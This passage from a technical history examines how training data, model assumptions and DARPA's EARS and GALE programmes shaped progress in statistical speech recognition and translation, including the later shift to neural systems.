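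Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that the field needed a change of approach that would alter the slope. He had made the same argument two years earlier in *There's No Data Like More Data*, which used only the first set of results and suggested that speech researchers might be squandering their data.

The conclusion is more reliable than the estimated number of hours. Zero errors is too strict a target, because people also make mistakes. The line for the unfiltered results reaches Lippmann's 4% error rate for human transcribers after about 1.1 million hours, compared with nearly 10 million for zero errors. The shape of the curve affects the estimate far more. A power law with no floor, in which each doubling of the training data removes about 5.4% of the errors, also passes within half a percentage point of all five unfiltered results, but it would take about 140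 billion hours to reach 4%.

The later results also show that the log-linear rule fails over a wide range. With accurate transcripts, the error rate was 53.1% after 0.2 hours of training speech, 33.3% after 1 hour, 20.7% after 33, 19.1% after 67 and 18.0% after 123. The reduction in error per doubling of the data fell from 8.5 points to 2.5, then 1.6 and then 1.3. A straight line through the last three results reaches zero at about 800,000 hours, which agrees with Moore's upper estimate. A line through all five would reach zero before 3,000 hours, which is far too optimistic.

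Moore's data stop at 140 hours, and large recognizers soon used much more. Adding the Fisher calls, paid for by the EARS programme, to the original Switchboard calls raised the total from 262 to 1,960 hours. If Moore's slope also applied to telephone speech, these 2.9 doublings would cut the error rate by about four points, a substantial gain but far too little to reach human accuracy. More data still helped on news too, accounting for most of BBN's gains in 2004.

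### Phrase-based translation

The curves for statistical translation cover a much wider range of data. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, trained phrase-based systems on random samples of two collections, one of 5 million Chinese-English sentence pairs from the United Nations and one of 18.3 million French-English pairs from the websites of governments and international organizations. BLEU scores rose by a nearly constant amount each time the data doubled, with no sign of a slowdown at the largest sizes. The last column extrapolates from their results to estimate how much data five more BLEU points would take.

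| Source language and test text | BLEU gain per doubling | Data needed for five more points |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, United Nations documents | 2.1 | 5 times as much |
| French, same collection as the training text | 1.5 | 10 times as much |
| French, documents on medicines | 1.1 | 23 times as much |
| Chinese, other sources | 0.6 | about 320 times as much |
| French, news | 0.6 | about 320 times as much |

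The benefit of more training data depended heavily on how closely that data resembled the test text, so two researchers with the same system could disagree about whether more data helped. A laboratory could gain five points on United Nations documents by collecting five times as much text, but the same gain on news would have required nearly 6 billion French sentence pairs.

Turchi and his co-authors used these results to argue that moderate increases in data could easily outweigh the small gains researchers got from adjusting their models. For example, they put the gain from 10% more Chinese data at 0.43 BLEU points, although their own slope implies only 0.29. The argument still holds for text like the training data, where about 40% more data would add a full point. On other Chinese texts, gaining one point would require more than three times the data, and changing the model could be much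 easier.

For French, doubling the translated text used for the phrase table improved translation about 30% more than doubling the English text used for the language model. But untranslated English text was much easier to find, so laboratories could double it many more times.

Google ran the largest of these experiments. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks, producing tables of up to 300 billion word sequences. According to Turchi and colleagues, the translation score rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, from billions of words to trillions. At half a point per doubling, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add about five points. A laboratory that had already used most of the text on the web could not increase its data a thousandfold again.

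Brants and colleagues also introduced Stupid Backoff, a method that used less computation to score word sequences missing from the training text. As the training text grew, its quality approached that of a leading, more careful method, so careful estimation of each probability mattered less.

### Why the returns were so small

In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008) investigated why improvement was slow. They trained 200 Spanish-to-English systems on random samples of up to 1.26 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They scored the output with the NIST metric, which is related to BLEU but uses a different scale. Systems trained on all the data scored about 7.5 on new sentences.

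They then tested the systems on sentences from the training data, where the systems scored about 11 and the reference translations about 15. The systems could not copy whole translations, because their phrases had at most seven words and most of the test sentences had more than 20. The systems could therefore translate much better when their phrase tables contained the right phrases.

Another experiment tested whether poor probability estimates were the problem. The researchers added random noise to every probability in the language and translation models of a smaller system. At the highest noise level, a probability of 0.4 could become anything from 0 to 0.8, but they reported that the score fell by no more than about 10%. Most of the system's knowledge was in its list of phrases, which was incomplete.

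They blamed Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. A larger collection mostly repeats common phrases, while new documents keep introducing phrases the system has never seen. They concluded that the field had reached a "performance wall" that neither realistic amounts of similar data nor better statistical estimation was likely to overcome. They mainly suggested adding linguistic rules or letting the system request translations of the sentences it would learn most from. They also acknowledged that "radically different representations of language" might change the situation.

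The test on familiar sentences shows that a phrase table can express good translations, but not that it is a good way to learn them. A phrase table stores "on Monday" and "on Tuesday" as separate entries, so examples of one add nothing to the entry for the other. A system that stores similar words in similar ways can learn about both from the same example, so it needs less data for rare phrases. The lack of data and the choice of representation were therefore not separate causes, although the 2008 analysis treated them as separate.

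*Learning to Translate* (Turchi, 2012), a later and longer study, again linked the constant gain per doubling of training data to Zipf's law. But it predicted, more accurately, that the curve's general shape would probably not change without major changes in how systems model language and learn from data.

### Where neural translation overtook

Neural machine translation was such a change. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and chooses each output word using the whole source sentence and the words it has already produced. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared neural and phrase-based translation from English to Spanish. They trained both kinds of system on the same parallel text, starting with 1/1,024 of it and doubling the amount ten times. They also tested a phrase-based system with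 an extra language model trained on 2 billion words.

*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) reproduces the scores for all eleven sizes. The table gives seven of them.

| English words of parallel text | Statistical | Statistical, large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 million | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
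| 12.1 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96.4 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 192.9 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 385.7 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the ordinary statistical system at about 15 million words of training data, and the statistical system with the large language model at more than 96 million. With the smallest amount of data, the neural system was useless. It translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. With 12 million words, it translated the same phrase well.

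A researcher who compared the two methods on a small collection would therefore have had good reason to reject neural translation. With 3 million words of training data, the neural system was 6.5 points behind the ordinary statistical system and 11.5 behind the one with the large language model. Bourlard had pointed to years of tuning as one reason a better method can look bad at first. These results suggest another, which is that the method may need more data before its advantage appears.

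However, the amount of training data neural translation needs to take the lead depends partly on how the systems are configured. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that earlier comparisons had used settings suited to large collections. They trained German-to-English systems on translated talks containing 3.2 million English words, then repeatedly halved the data and trained again, down to 100,000 words.

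| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 15.9 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| Neural, earlier settings | 0.0 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Neural, tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 |

With the earlier settings, the neural system did worse than the statistical system at both sizes. After tuning, it did better at every size. General improvements in neural design and training added 6 to 7 points at the smallest and largest sizes. With 100,000 words, splitting words into a smaller set of recurring pieces added another 4.9 points, because fewer pieces were too rare for the network to learn. Stronger dropout added a further 3.4 points. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and removes whole words during training, so that the network relies less on memorized details.

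Tuning also made the neural curve less steep, because it helped most where there was least data. The untuned system gained the most per doubling only because it scored so low with little data. A steep learning curve can therefore reflect poor use of small datasets as well as good use of large ones.

The comparison somewhat favored neural translation. Sennrich and Zhang gave neither system additional text in one language, reasoning that neural systems could now use such text too. But in the English-to-Spanish experiment, the large language model had added 5.4 points to the statistical system with the smallest training set. A similar gain would have put the statistical system ahead again at 100,000 words. Sennrich and Zhang also put the earlier crossover above 100 million words, which is true only for the system with the large language model. Many of their improvements dated from 2016 or later,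 so the result doesn't show that researchers could have beaten statistical translation with so little data in 2014.

More data could also make a neural system much worse. In a German-to-English experiment, Khayrallah and Koehn added a noisy web collection as large as the clean training text. The statistical system gained 1.2 points, while the neural system lost 9.9. The most damaging kind of noise in their tests was German sentences paired with copies of themselves instead of English translations. Adding an amount equal to 5% of the clean text lowered the neural score from 27.2 to 17.6, but the statistical score by only 0.2. The other experiments used random samples of a single collection, so their smooth curves don't predict what will happen when a laboratory doubles its data by adding poorer material.

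### How neural methods changed the curve

A new method can lower the error at every amount of data, make it fall faster as data grow, or remove a floor below which it would not fall. In translation, the clearest effect of neural systems was a higher score with plenty of data, though over much of the range they also improved faster as data grew. In Koehn and Knowles's English-to-Spanish experiment, the neural system's lead over the ordinary statistical system grew from 1.0 point at 24 million words to 2.3 at 96 million and 2.5 at 193 million. It was still 2.5 at 386 million, since both systems gained 0.8 points from the last doubling. Their chart gives the statistical system a final score of 28.6, but their text gives 28.4, which would make the final lead 2.7 and mean that the neural system was still improving slightly faster at the end.

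If the ordinary statistical system had kept gaining 0.8 BLEU points per doubling of its parallel text, it would have needed nearly nine times as much to match the neural system's final score. The system with the large language model trailed by 0.7 points and had gained only 0.3 from its last doubling, so at that rate it would have needed about five times as much. Both estimates may be too low, because BLEU tended to underrate neural translations. The change of method raised scores as much as roughly two to three doublings of the data would have, when each doubling already meant finding hundreds of millions of translated words.

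There is little evidence that neural translation removed a limit that statistical systems had reached. Scores for French and Chinese were still rising at the largest training sizes, as were those of the ordinary statistical system in the English-to-Spanish comparison. The version with the large language model came closest to levelling off, with its gain per doubling of the training data falling from 1.6 BLEU points at the start to 0.3 at the end. But the neural system's gain also shrank, from 1.8 points to 1.1 and then 0.8 over the last three doublings. Some of this flattening may come from BLEU itself, because even excellent translations don't score 100.

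Researchers later found more regular curves by measuring a neural system's loss, which is lower when the system gives higher probabilities to the words of human translations. The loss falls approximately as a power law as training data increase, so they could predict the results of large experiments from much smaller ones. This supports the idea that neural systems also get diminishing returns from data. But translation quality may not improve as steadily as loss falls, and these curves don't show how statistical systems would have compared.

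For speech, this kind of evidence is incomplete. Moore's lines are for the GMM-HMM, and a fair comparison would need a neural recognizer trained on the same sets of recordings at several sizes. A 1999 study varied the size of a neural network and its training data together, but did not settle how the two methods would compare with thousands of hours. The later comparison between a neural recognizer trained on 309 hours and a GMM-HMM trained on about 2,000 hours can show how much data the new method replaced. But it used only one amount of data for each method, so it leaves open whether the neural network would also have gained more from the next doubling of its training data.

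## Experiments that located the faults of the old models

To find which part of a recognizer was holding it back, some speech researchers changed the test audio instead of the recognizer. They built artificial recordings that matched the recognizer's assumptions, then made them more realistic in steps and measured how many errors each step added. In one experiment, a recognizer had an error rate of 44.7% on real meetings but 1.9% on rearranged audio in which each frame was independent of its neighbours.

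### Speech generated by the model itself

A GMM-HMM can both recognize and generate speech. To generate it, a program looks up the words of a transcript in the pronunciation dictionary, picks a duration for each state, and draws a random feature vector from that state's Gaussians for every frame. The resulting data fit the model perfectly, so any errors when the model recognizes this data come from words that are hard to tell apart under the model.

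A team at Dragon Systems did this with Switchboard transcripts in 1998. McAllaster and Gillick (1999) reprint the results in *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data*. The team trained two acoustic models, each on a separate set of about 30 hours of calls, and used the first to generate the artificial speech. The second model gives the fairer test, because the first was recognizing its own output.

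| Test audio | WER, first model | WER, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Artificial, dictionary pronunciations | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Artificial, pronunciations people actually used | 41.3% | 43.9% |

For the last row, the team used phoneticians' transcripts of the sounds speakers made. In 72 minutes of conversation, people said "that" 328 times and pronounced it in 117 different ways, but Dragon's dictionary listed only two. Artificial speech with the transcribed pronunciations was almost as hard to recognize as real speech. McAllaster and Gillick therefore blamed most of the errors on varied pronunciation and the recognizer's failure to model it.

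They also checked whether the training procedure was at fault. They used a model to generate 32 hours of artificial speech, trained a new model on it, and tested both on further artificial speech. The original model had an error rate of 9.0% and the new one 10.6%. Halving the training speech to 16 hours made no clear difference, but cutting it to two hours raised the error rate to 16.4%. Training could therefore recover most of a model's structure from a modest amount of speech, provided that the speech fitted the model.

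### Rearranging real frames

Twelve years after the Dragon experiments, Steven Wegmann and Larry Gillick, by then at Nuance, reached a different diagnosis in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* They thought that the gains from more recordings and better training had slowed and "may well have run their course". They suspected that the fault lay in the assumption that frames are independent given the state. Under this assumption, the model treats every frame in the middle of a certain vowel as a separate random draw. But if a speaker's vowel is unusual in one frame, it will usually be just as unusual in the next.

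The assumption makes the recognizer overconfident. Suppose ten nearly identical frames each favour the wrong word by 2 to 1. Together they provide little more evidence than one frame, but the model multiplies their odds and gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The recognizer would then choose the wrong word even if the language model correctly favoured the other by 100 to 1.

Wegmann and Gillick used resampling to measure the damage. Their program matched each frame of the test recordings to a state and pooled the frames from the same state. It then replaced every frame with a random one from the same pool. The new recording had the same length and the same sequence of states. Its frames still came from real speech, so they fitted the Gaussians just as badly, but they were now independent of each other.

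The test used newspaper sentences read aloud and a simple recognizer with a single Gaussian per state. Each state lasted 3.4 frames on average.

| Frames in the test audio | WER |
|---|---|
| All real, in their original places | 17.7% |
| First real frame of each state, repeated until the state ends | 23.8% |
| All resampled | 0.6% |
| One resampled frame per state, repeated until the state ends | 4.4% |
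| First frame of each state real, the others resampled | 5.7% |

Putting fewer than a third of the real frames back in their places raised the error rate from 0.6% to 5.7%. The rows with repeated frames suggest that this happened because most real frames add little new information to the ones before them. Repeating the first real frame discarded more than two thirds of the recording but raised errors by only about a third. With resampled frames, the same change multiplied errors by seven.

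The shape of the distributions mattered much less. Fully simulated speech, which also fitted the Gaussians, had an error rate of 0.2%, only a few tenths of a percentage point lower than resampled speech.

Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011) tested the model's components more systematically in *Don't multiply lightly*. They started with fully simulated speech and substituted one real component at a time, such as the real durations of the states. The independence assumptions again appeared to do far more harm than any other mismatch. Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues used a similar procedure on recorded meetings in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR* (ASR is automatic speech recognition). They resampled single frames, then all the consecutive frames of a state, then whole phones and whole words. Frames within a piece keep their real dependence on each other, but separate pieces are independent,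 so resampling longer pieces preserves more of the dependence in real speech.

| Test audio | Close microphone | Distant microphone | Trained on close, tested on distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.4% | 1.8% | 43.0% |
| Resampled frames | 1.9% | 3.4% | 59.9% |
| Resampled states | 9.6% | 23.2% | 75.8% |
| Resampled phones | 21.4% | 45.5% | 80.6% |
| Resampled words | 37.6% | 63.5% | 80.6% |
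| Real speech | 44.7% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

With the close microphone, the error rate rose fivefold from resampled frames to resampled states. Both versions consist of real frames assigned to the right states, so neither the features nor the Gaussians can explain the increase. The main difference is that neighbouring frames within a resampled state come from the same moment of speech. The largest increase in percentage points came between resampled phones and resampled words, at 16.2 points compared with 7.7 for the step to whole states. Dependence over longer stretches of speech, which the model also leaves out, therefore added even more errors.

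The last column shows a separate fault, which appeared when the training and test microphones differed. Even simulated speech then had an error rate of 43.0%, because the same sound produced different features on the two microphones. Shifting the Gaussians to suit the new microphone reduced this to 15.4%, still more than ten times the 1.4% for matched recordings. In this condition, Parthasarathi and colleagues attributed about as many errors to the features as to the independence assumption. This helps explain why practitioners found recognizers so brittle when the room or the microphone changed.

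### Objections to the diagnosis

Other changes to the models could remove many of the errors without dropping the independence assumption, even though the resampling results suggest that dependence between frames caused almost all of them. On the newspaper sentences, using ten Gaussians per state instead of one reduced the error rate from 18% to 12%, and a larger, more elaborate model brought it below 6%. Wegmann and Gillick believed, without testing it, that this was close to the limit for a single hidden Markov model with ordinary training, and that dependence caused the remaining errors.

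Resampled speech may also be easier for reasons that no better model could exploit. In the discussion after Cohen and Wegmann's 2013 presentation, transcribed on the site SuperLectures, a listener pointed out that ten people saying a word once may provide more information than one person saying it ten times. Mixing speakers probably explains only a small part of the effect in read speech, since resampling each speaker's frames separately raised the error rate from 0.6% to only 2.0%. But frames from different moments can carry more information even when they come from one person. Wegmann agreed that the very low error rates could not be used to predict what a better model would achieve.

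Another listener said that researchers had already tried models that avoid the assumption within a phone by scoring the whole phone at once, but that these models had always performed worse on their own. Wegmann replied that nobody had measured why. Even a correct diagnosis could therefore lead researchers to replace the faulty model with a worse one.

The artificial speech in the Dragon experiment had independent frames, yet the error rate was 43.9% when the pronunciations were real. The two diagnoses, dependence between frames and faulty pronunciation models, probably overlap. If someone pronounces "that" in an unusual way, a whole run of frames fits the model poorly, and resampling breaks up the run by mixing in frames from more typical pronunciations. Some of the errors blamed on dependence in resampling experiments may therefore be pronunciation errors.

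### The mistakes of BBN's 2004 system

The resampling studies mostly used deliberately simple recognizers, but Duta, Schwartz and Makhoul (2006) examined the errors of a full competitive system, which their laboratory, BBN, had entered in the 2004 tests of news and telephone speech. In *Analysis of the errors produced by the 2004 BBN speech recognition system*, they found that many of the remaining errors came in clusters and had specific causes, which differed somewhat between news and telephone calls. They estimated how much of the error rate came from word fragments, hesitations, unlikely phrasing and words missing from the system's vocabulary. Correct words also came in clusters, mostly where the system had only one candidate for each word.

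A stretch of unusual speech would produce clusters of errors if it misled the acoustic model frame after frame. But an n-gram language model could produce them too, because one wrong word distorts the probabilities of the next few. An analysis of finished transcripts can't easily separate these causes, whereas resampling can change one property of the audio at a time. The BBN study also discusses disagreement among human transcribers about what was said, which means that even a perfect recognizer would have some errors when scored against one person's transcript.

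### Search errors and model errors in translation

A phrase-based translation system can fail in two main ways. In a search error, the model gives a good translation the highest score, but the decoder discards it. In a model error, a wrong translation has the highest score. When a better translation than the system's output is available, researchers can tell which error occurred by scoring both with the model. If the better translation scores higher, the search failed, and a wider search might help. If it scores lower, a wider search would only find the wrong translation more reliably.

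Search errors were probably not the main limit on phrase-based systems, since Koehn, Och and Marcu needed to keep only 100 partial translations per group.

Model errors also have two possible sources, since the phrase table may lack the necessary phrases, or it may contain them while the scoring prefers others. Oracle decoding separates these cases. If S(f) is the set of all translations of sentence f that the phrase table and the reordering rules allow, then

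**system output = the translation in S(f) with the highest model score**

**oracle output = the translation in S(f) with the highest BLEU score against the reference**

Wisniewski, Allauzen and Yvon used this method in 2010 to assess phrase tables separately from the rest of the system. If a system has a BLEU score of 25 and its oracle scores 45, the phrase table allows translations much closer to the reference than the ones the system chooses, so better scoring could help a great deal. If the oracle scores only 28, the system would need new phrases or a different way of building translations to improve much.

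The oracle is an optimistic guide because it uses the reference to choose its output. It can assemble a sentence from fragments that happen to match, and BLEU sometimes scores such a sentence as highly as a good translation. A large gap also doesn't mean that a practical scoring method could find the oracle's choice without the reference.

The main evidence for missing phrases in the Spanish-to-English experiments by Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini is that their systems did much better on sentences from the training data. But training on a sentence improves a system's scoring of possible translations as well as its supply of phrases. An oracle score on the unfamiliar sentences would show more directly whether good translations were missing or just ranked too low.

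### Whether neural recognizers removed the assumption

The old recognizers already had features that compensated for the independence assumption, although engineers had not always designed them for that purpose. One was the large weight on the language model. On simulated speech, Wegmann and Gillick's recognizer had an error rate of 2.0% with the usual weight of 16 and 0.2% with a weight of 1. Recognizers need the larger weight on real speech because the acoustic model counts the same evidence many times.

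Discriminative training, which favours the correct transcript over its competitors, seems to have helped in a similar way. When Wegmann and Gillick left the weight at 16 on simulated speech, 100 rounds of this training reduced the error rate from 2.0% to 0.7% by adjusting the Gaussians to offset the wrong weight. On real speech, ten rounds reduced it from 18% to 12%. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012) give their explanation in the title of a later paper, *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*.

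If a model's form is wrong, even unlimited recordings can only provide the best parameters for that form. But larger collections also allow more states and Gaussians, and models enriched this way made far fewer errors on the newspaper sentences. The diagnosis therefore doesn't establish how far the GMM-HMM could have improved with more data.

The neural hybrids that overtook the Gaussian models from 2011 kept the independence assumption. A network, rather than Gaussians, supplies the score b_j(y_t) in the Viterbi formula, but the decoder still multiplies these scores from frame to frame as if each were independent evidence. The network can use neighbouring frames to compute each score, but successive scores then draw on much of the same audio.

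Ravuri and Wegmann (2016) tested these hybrids with resampled speech in *How Neural Network Depth Compensates for HMM Conditional Independence Assumptions*. Deeper networks helped little when the frames were independent. They improved recognition only once the researchers restored some of the dependence, which suggests that the extra layers were compensating for the false independence assumption. But accuracy fell substantially as the test speech became more realistic, and Ravuri and Wegmann concluded that recognizers still needed a better model of how speech changes over time.

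## Two large programmes that tested the old methods

In the 2000s, DARPA tried to improve statistical speech recognition and translation through two large programmes that gave competing teams money and data. The first, EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), began in 2002 and halved the error rate on a fixed set of telephone calls in a little over two years. The second, GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), began in 2005 and worked mainly on Arabic and Chinese. Its teams largely met their first targets, but in the third year the best team missed three of its four targets for Chinese. The old methods could still improve a great deal, but about half of the improvement in EARS came from extra data, and multiplying the data again would have been very expensive.

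### A fivefold cut in five years

The goal of EARS was to reduce the word error rate (WER) to a fifth of its initial level on telephone conversations within five years, and to a third on broadcasts within three and a half. Woodland (2004), in *EARS STT Overview*, gives the required reduction as 27% a year, more than three times what Cambridge had managed between 2000 and 2002. DARPA would use these targets to decide whether to continue the programme. The recognizers also had to speed up from unlimited computing time to real time.

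Four groups took part: BBN with LIMSI and two universities; Cambridge; IBM; and SRI with the Berkeley institute ICSI and the University of Washington. They competed in tests run by NIST, whose *The Rich Transcription Spring 2003 (RT-03S) Evaluation Plan* (2003) also opened the tests to outside volunteers. But the four groups shared transcripts, software and intermediate results, and explained their methods to each other at small workshops.

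NIST's yearly tests used new recordings, which made progress hard to measure, so EARS added a progress test that stayed the same. Only the EARS laboratories received its recordings, and they never saw the reference transcripts or detailed results. The baseline was the error rate of BBN's 2002 systems. The table gives the telephone targets and results, with computing time as a multiple of the audio's length.

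| Year | Target WER | Time allowed | WER achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (baseline) | – | unlimited | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | unlimited | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 20 times | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | 10 times | – |
| 2007 | 5.6% | real time | – |

The 13.5% comes from BBN and LIMSI's joint system, which made 51% fewer errors than the baseline. In *Advances in transcription of broadcast news and conversational telephone speech* (2006), Matsoukas, Gauvain and colleagues date this work from May 2002 to September 2004, so errors fell by roughly 27% a year, almost exactly the rate DARPA had demanded. On broadcasts, the same laboratories reduced errors by 47% from a baseline of 18.0%, which implies an error rate of about 9.5%, very close to the 2004 target of 9.6%.

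Most of the telephone gain came early. Errors fell by 37% between the baseline and the 2003 test, but the baseline may have been weak. BBN had trailed Cambridge by almost four points in the 2000 test, so some of the reduction could be catching up. Prasad and colleagues report a further reduction of 22.8%, from 17.5% to 13.5%, between spring 2003 and autumn 2004. IBM reported a similar reduction over the same period, 21% relative to the best 2003 system. Over some 18 months, these reductions come to about 15% a year, well short of 27%.

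But the 2004 systems had far less computing time. BBN and LIMSI's 2003 system took 480 times the length of the audio, and its successor took 18 times. Having less time probably raised the error rate by less than a percentage point, because the best 2003 systems had error rates of 17.4% with unlimited time and 18.2% at ten times real time. Even measured from 18.2%, the error rate fell by only 26% over the 18 months, so progress still slowed.

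The targets after 2004 were harder, and Woodland called them "extremely challenging". To meet the 2005 target, the laboratories would have had to remove another 26% of the errors in one year with about half the computing time. Real-time recognition was further behind. IBM's 2004 real-time system had an error rate of 19.0% on that year's test, compared with 15.2% for the version that took ten times as long.

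The final target of 5.6% was also close to the rate at which human transcribers disagree. If 3% of the words were so unclear that even a perfect recognizer would differ from the reference, reducing the measured rate from 27.8% to 5.6% would mean reducing avoidable errors from 24.8% to 2.6%, more than ninefold. The laboratories proposed scoring only the passages where two independent human transcripts agreed.

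### How much the extra data contributed

EARS paid for about 2,000 hours of Fisher calls. To keep the cost down, transcribers worked quickly, spending five to eight hours on each hour of speech and accepting more mistakes than usual. The training data for telephone speech grew from less than 400 hours to between 2,100 and 2,300.

BBN measured the effect on the 2003 test with an otherwise simple system. With 370 hours of training speech, the error rate was 24.6%. Adding the Fisher transcripts to the language model reduced it to 23.3%, and also adding the recordings to the acoustic model reduced it to 21.5%. The total reduction was about 1.2 points per doubling of the speech, close to the 1.3 or 1.4 that Moore had found for broadcast news. In a similar comparison by Chen and colleagues, increasing the training speech from 360 to 2,100 hours reduced IBM's error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, or 1.7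 points per doubling.

In BBN's results, the new data removed about 12% of the errors on the Fisher part of the 2003 test and 13% on the Switchboard part. These similar gains suggest that the data did not help mainly by resembling the progress test, which consisted of Fisher calls.

The laboratories also listed where their gains since 2003 came from. BBN attributed 3.5 of 5.1 percentage points to the Fisher data, LIMSI 2.5 of slightly more than 5, and IBM roughly half. These divisions are approximate, because BBN nearly doubled the number of Gaussians in its acoustic model when it added the recordings, and a smaller collection might not have supported so many. Two techniques that other researchers had published in the 1990s accounted for 1.7 points of LIMSI's modelling gain. New modelling ideas therefore probably contributed less to the field's best systems than LIMSI's list implies.

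Another sixfold increase would have required 12,000 to 14,000 hours of speech, and even quick transcription would have taken at least 50,000 hours of work. At BBN's rate of improvement, the extra data would have removed about three more points from the error rate. In February 2004, Woodland noted that the data budget already didn't cover as many Fisher calls as the laboratories wanted.

### The early end of EARS

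The University of Cambridge's EARS project had five years of funding from May 2002, according to the university's *HTK Rich Audio Transcription*. However, Chen and colleagues date the programme from 2002 to 2004, and the published progress-test results also end in 2004. Poor results don't easily explain the apparent early end, because BBN and LIMSI beat the 2004 telephone target by two points.

A change of priorities, of the kind Pieraccini described, is a more likely explanation. GALE began the year after the last EARS test, employed many of the same laboratories, and took over the transcription of Arabic and Chinese. In *Language Research at DARPA*, GALE's manager, Olive (2006), lists the advances from EARS among the components GALE would build on. But he doesn't say that GALE replaced EARS, so this explanation is an inference from the timing.

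The funding and the common tests ended together, so their loss could explain any slowdown on English telephone calls after 2004 as much as the limits of the GMM-HMM do.

### GALE's targets and budget

GALE was meant to let English speakers use Arabic and Chinese material directly. Its systems had to transcribe foreign speech, translate speech and text into English, and find the information that answered an analyst's question, a step called distillation. The sources included newswire, web text, broadcast news and the less formal speech of interviews and discussion programmes. DARPA hired three teams, led by BBN, IBM and SRI, and could drop the weakest each year or close the programme.

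The funding was substantial, though the public figures cover more than GALE. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006) gives $53.1 million for language translation in fiscal 2005 and $65.7 million in 2006, with $83.9 million planned for 2007. The *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2007) also includes two-way translation in this budget line. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN received $13 million for Arabic and another $5 million for Chinese in the third year.

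DARPA expressed its targets as accuracy, which is 100% minus HTER, the share of words a person has to edit. Olive put the accuracy of existing systems at 55% for text and 35% for speech. The targets were 75% and 65% after one year, and 95% for both after five. In the four years after the first target, HTER would have to fall from 25% to 5% for text, or about 33% a year, and from 35% to 5% for speech, or almost 39% a year. Both rates are steeper than the 27% demanded in EARS.

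Olive didn't expect to reach 95% by adding data to the existing systems. He noted that statistical translation needed large collections of text and was sensitive to changes of subject. His proposals included combining statistics with grammatical rules, analysing the structure of words, and working out who did what to whom. Like other critics of BLEU, he thought it favoured statistical systems, so GALE used HTER instead.

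### The first-year results

The teams received the test in June 2006. *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (Bergstein, 2006) reports that the BBN team achieved 75.3% accuracy on Arabic text, 75.2% on Chinese text, 69.4% on Arabic speech and 67.1% on Chinese speech. All four exceeded the targets, but the two for text by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. DARPA kept all three teams.

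In *Rosetta*, Roukos (2006) breaks down the IBM team's speech results. Recognition errors are counted by word in Arabic and by character in Chinese, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

| Material | Recognition errors, development recordings | Recognition errors, official test | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic news | 13.7% | 24.4% | 29.2% |
| Arabic conversation | 21.5% | 34.0% | 35.6% |
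| Chinese news | 12.9% | 13.4% | 32.4% |
| Chinese conversation | 20.7% | 24.1% | 37.1% |

The team stayed within the 35% limit on average in both languages, but exceeded it on conversation. Its Arabic recognizer did much worse on the official test than on the recordings IBM used during development, partly because the test included a Lebanese broadcaster for which IBM had very little training speech. In Chinese, recognition worked well on news, but almost a third of the translated words still needed editing, so translation probably accounted for most of the remaining difficulty there.

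Roukos also shows how strongly HTER depended on the editors. Several people corrected each sentence, and the official score used the version with the fewest edits. For the IBM team's Arabic newswire, this procedure reduced HTER from 21.2% after the first round of editing to 16.5%. On a subset of 18 documents, IBM's own editors arrived at 32.9% for output that the official editors had scored at 19.2%. Only the official score would meet the 25% limit for text. The two groups of editors ranked the three teams in the same order, so HTER was more reliable for comparing systems than for deciding whether one had met a fixed target.

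### Later phases

For the second year, DARPA required teams to reach a high accuracy on a very large share of the documents, so good translations could no longer make up for bad ones in an average. This was sensible for military users, but the first and second targets therefore measured different things. BBN met or exceeded its goals for newswire and broadcast news in both years, according to Speech Technology.

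Results were more uneven in the third phase. Makhoul (2010) reports in *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III* that the BBN team met all four Arabic targets, for newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. In Chinese, it met only the web text target and came close on the other three. It also met every distillation target. BBN had the best results of any team in both languages, so the missed Chinese targets were not a problem specific to BBN. Human translators were also less accurate on the Chinese material, which suggests that the misses were partly due to the difficulty of the task.

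Speech recognition was still improving, but at very different rates. BBN's errors fell by 12% to 17% in Arabic and 5% to 9% in Chinese during this phase. However, BBN had started to use recordings segmented by hand, which alone reduced errors by 6% in Arabic and 5% in Chinese. Without this help, the improvement would have been roughly 6% to 12% in Arabic and 0% to 4% in Chinese. Two partners on the same team did better. Cambridge reported 16% fewer Arabic errors and about 9% fewer Chinese errors than with its previous system, and LIMSI reported reductions of 20% in Arabic and over 15% in Chinese.

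Error rates still differed widely between kinds of speech. On the 2008 evaluation recordings, BBN's Chinese system got 18.7% of characters wrong on broadcast conversation, about four times its 4.6% error rate on broadcast news. Recognition of news was nearing the point where little more could be gained.

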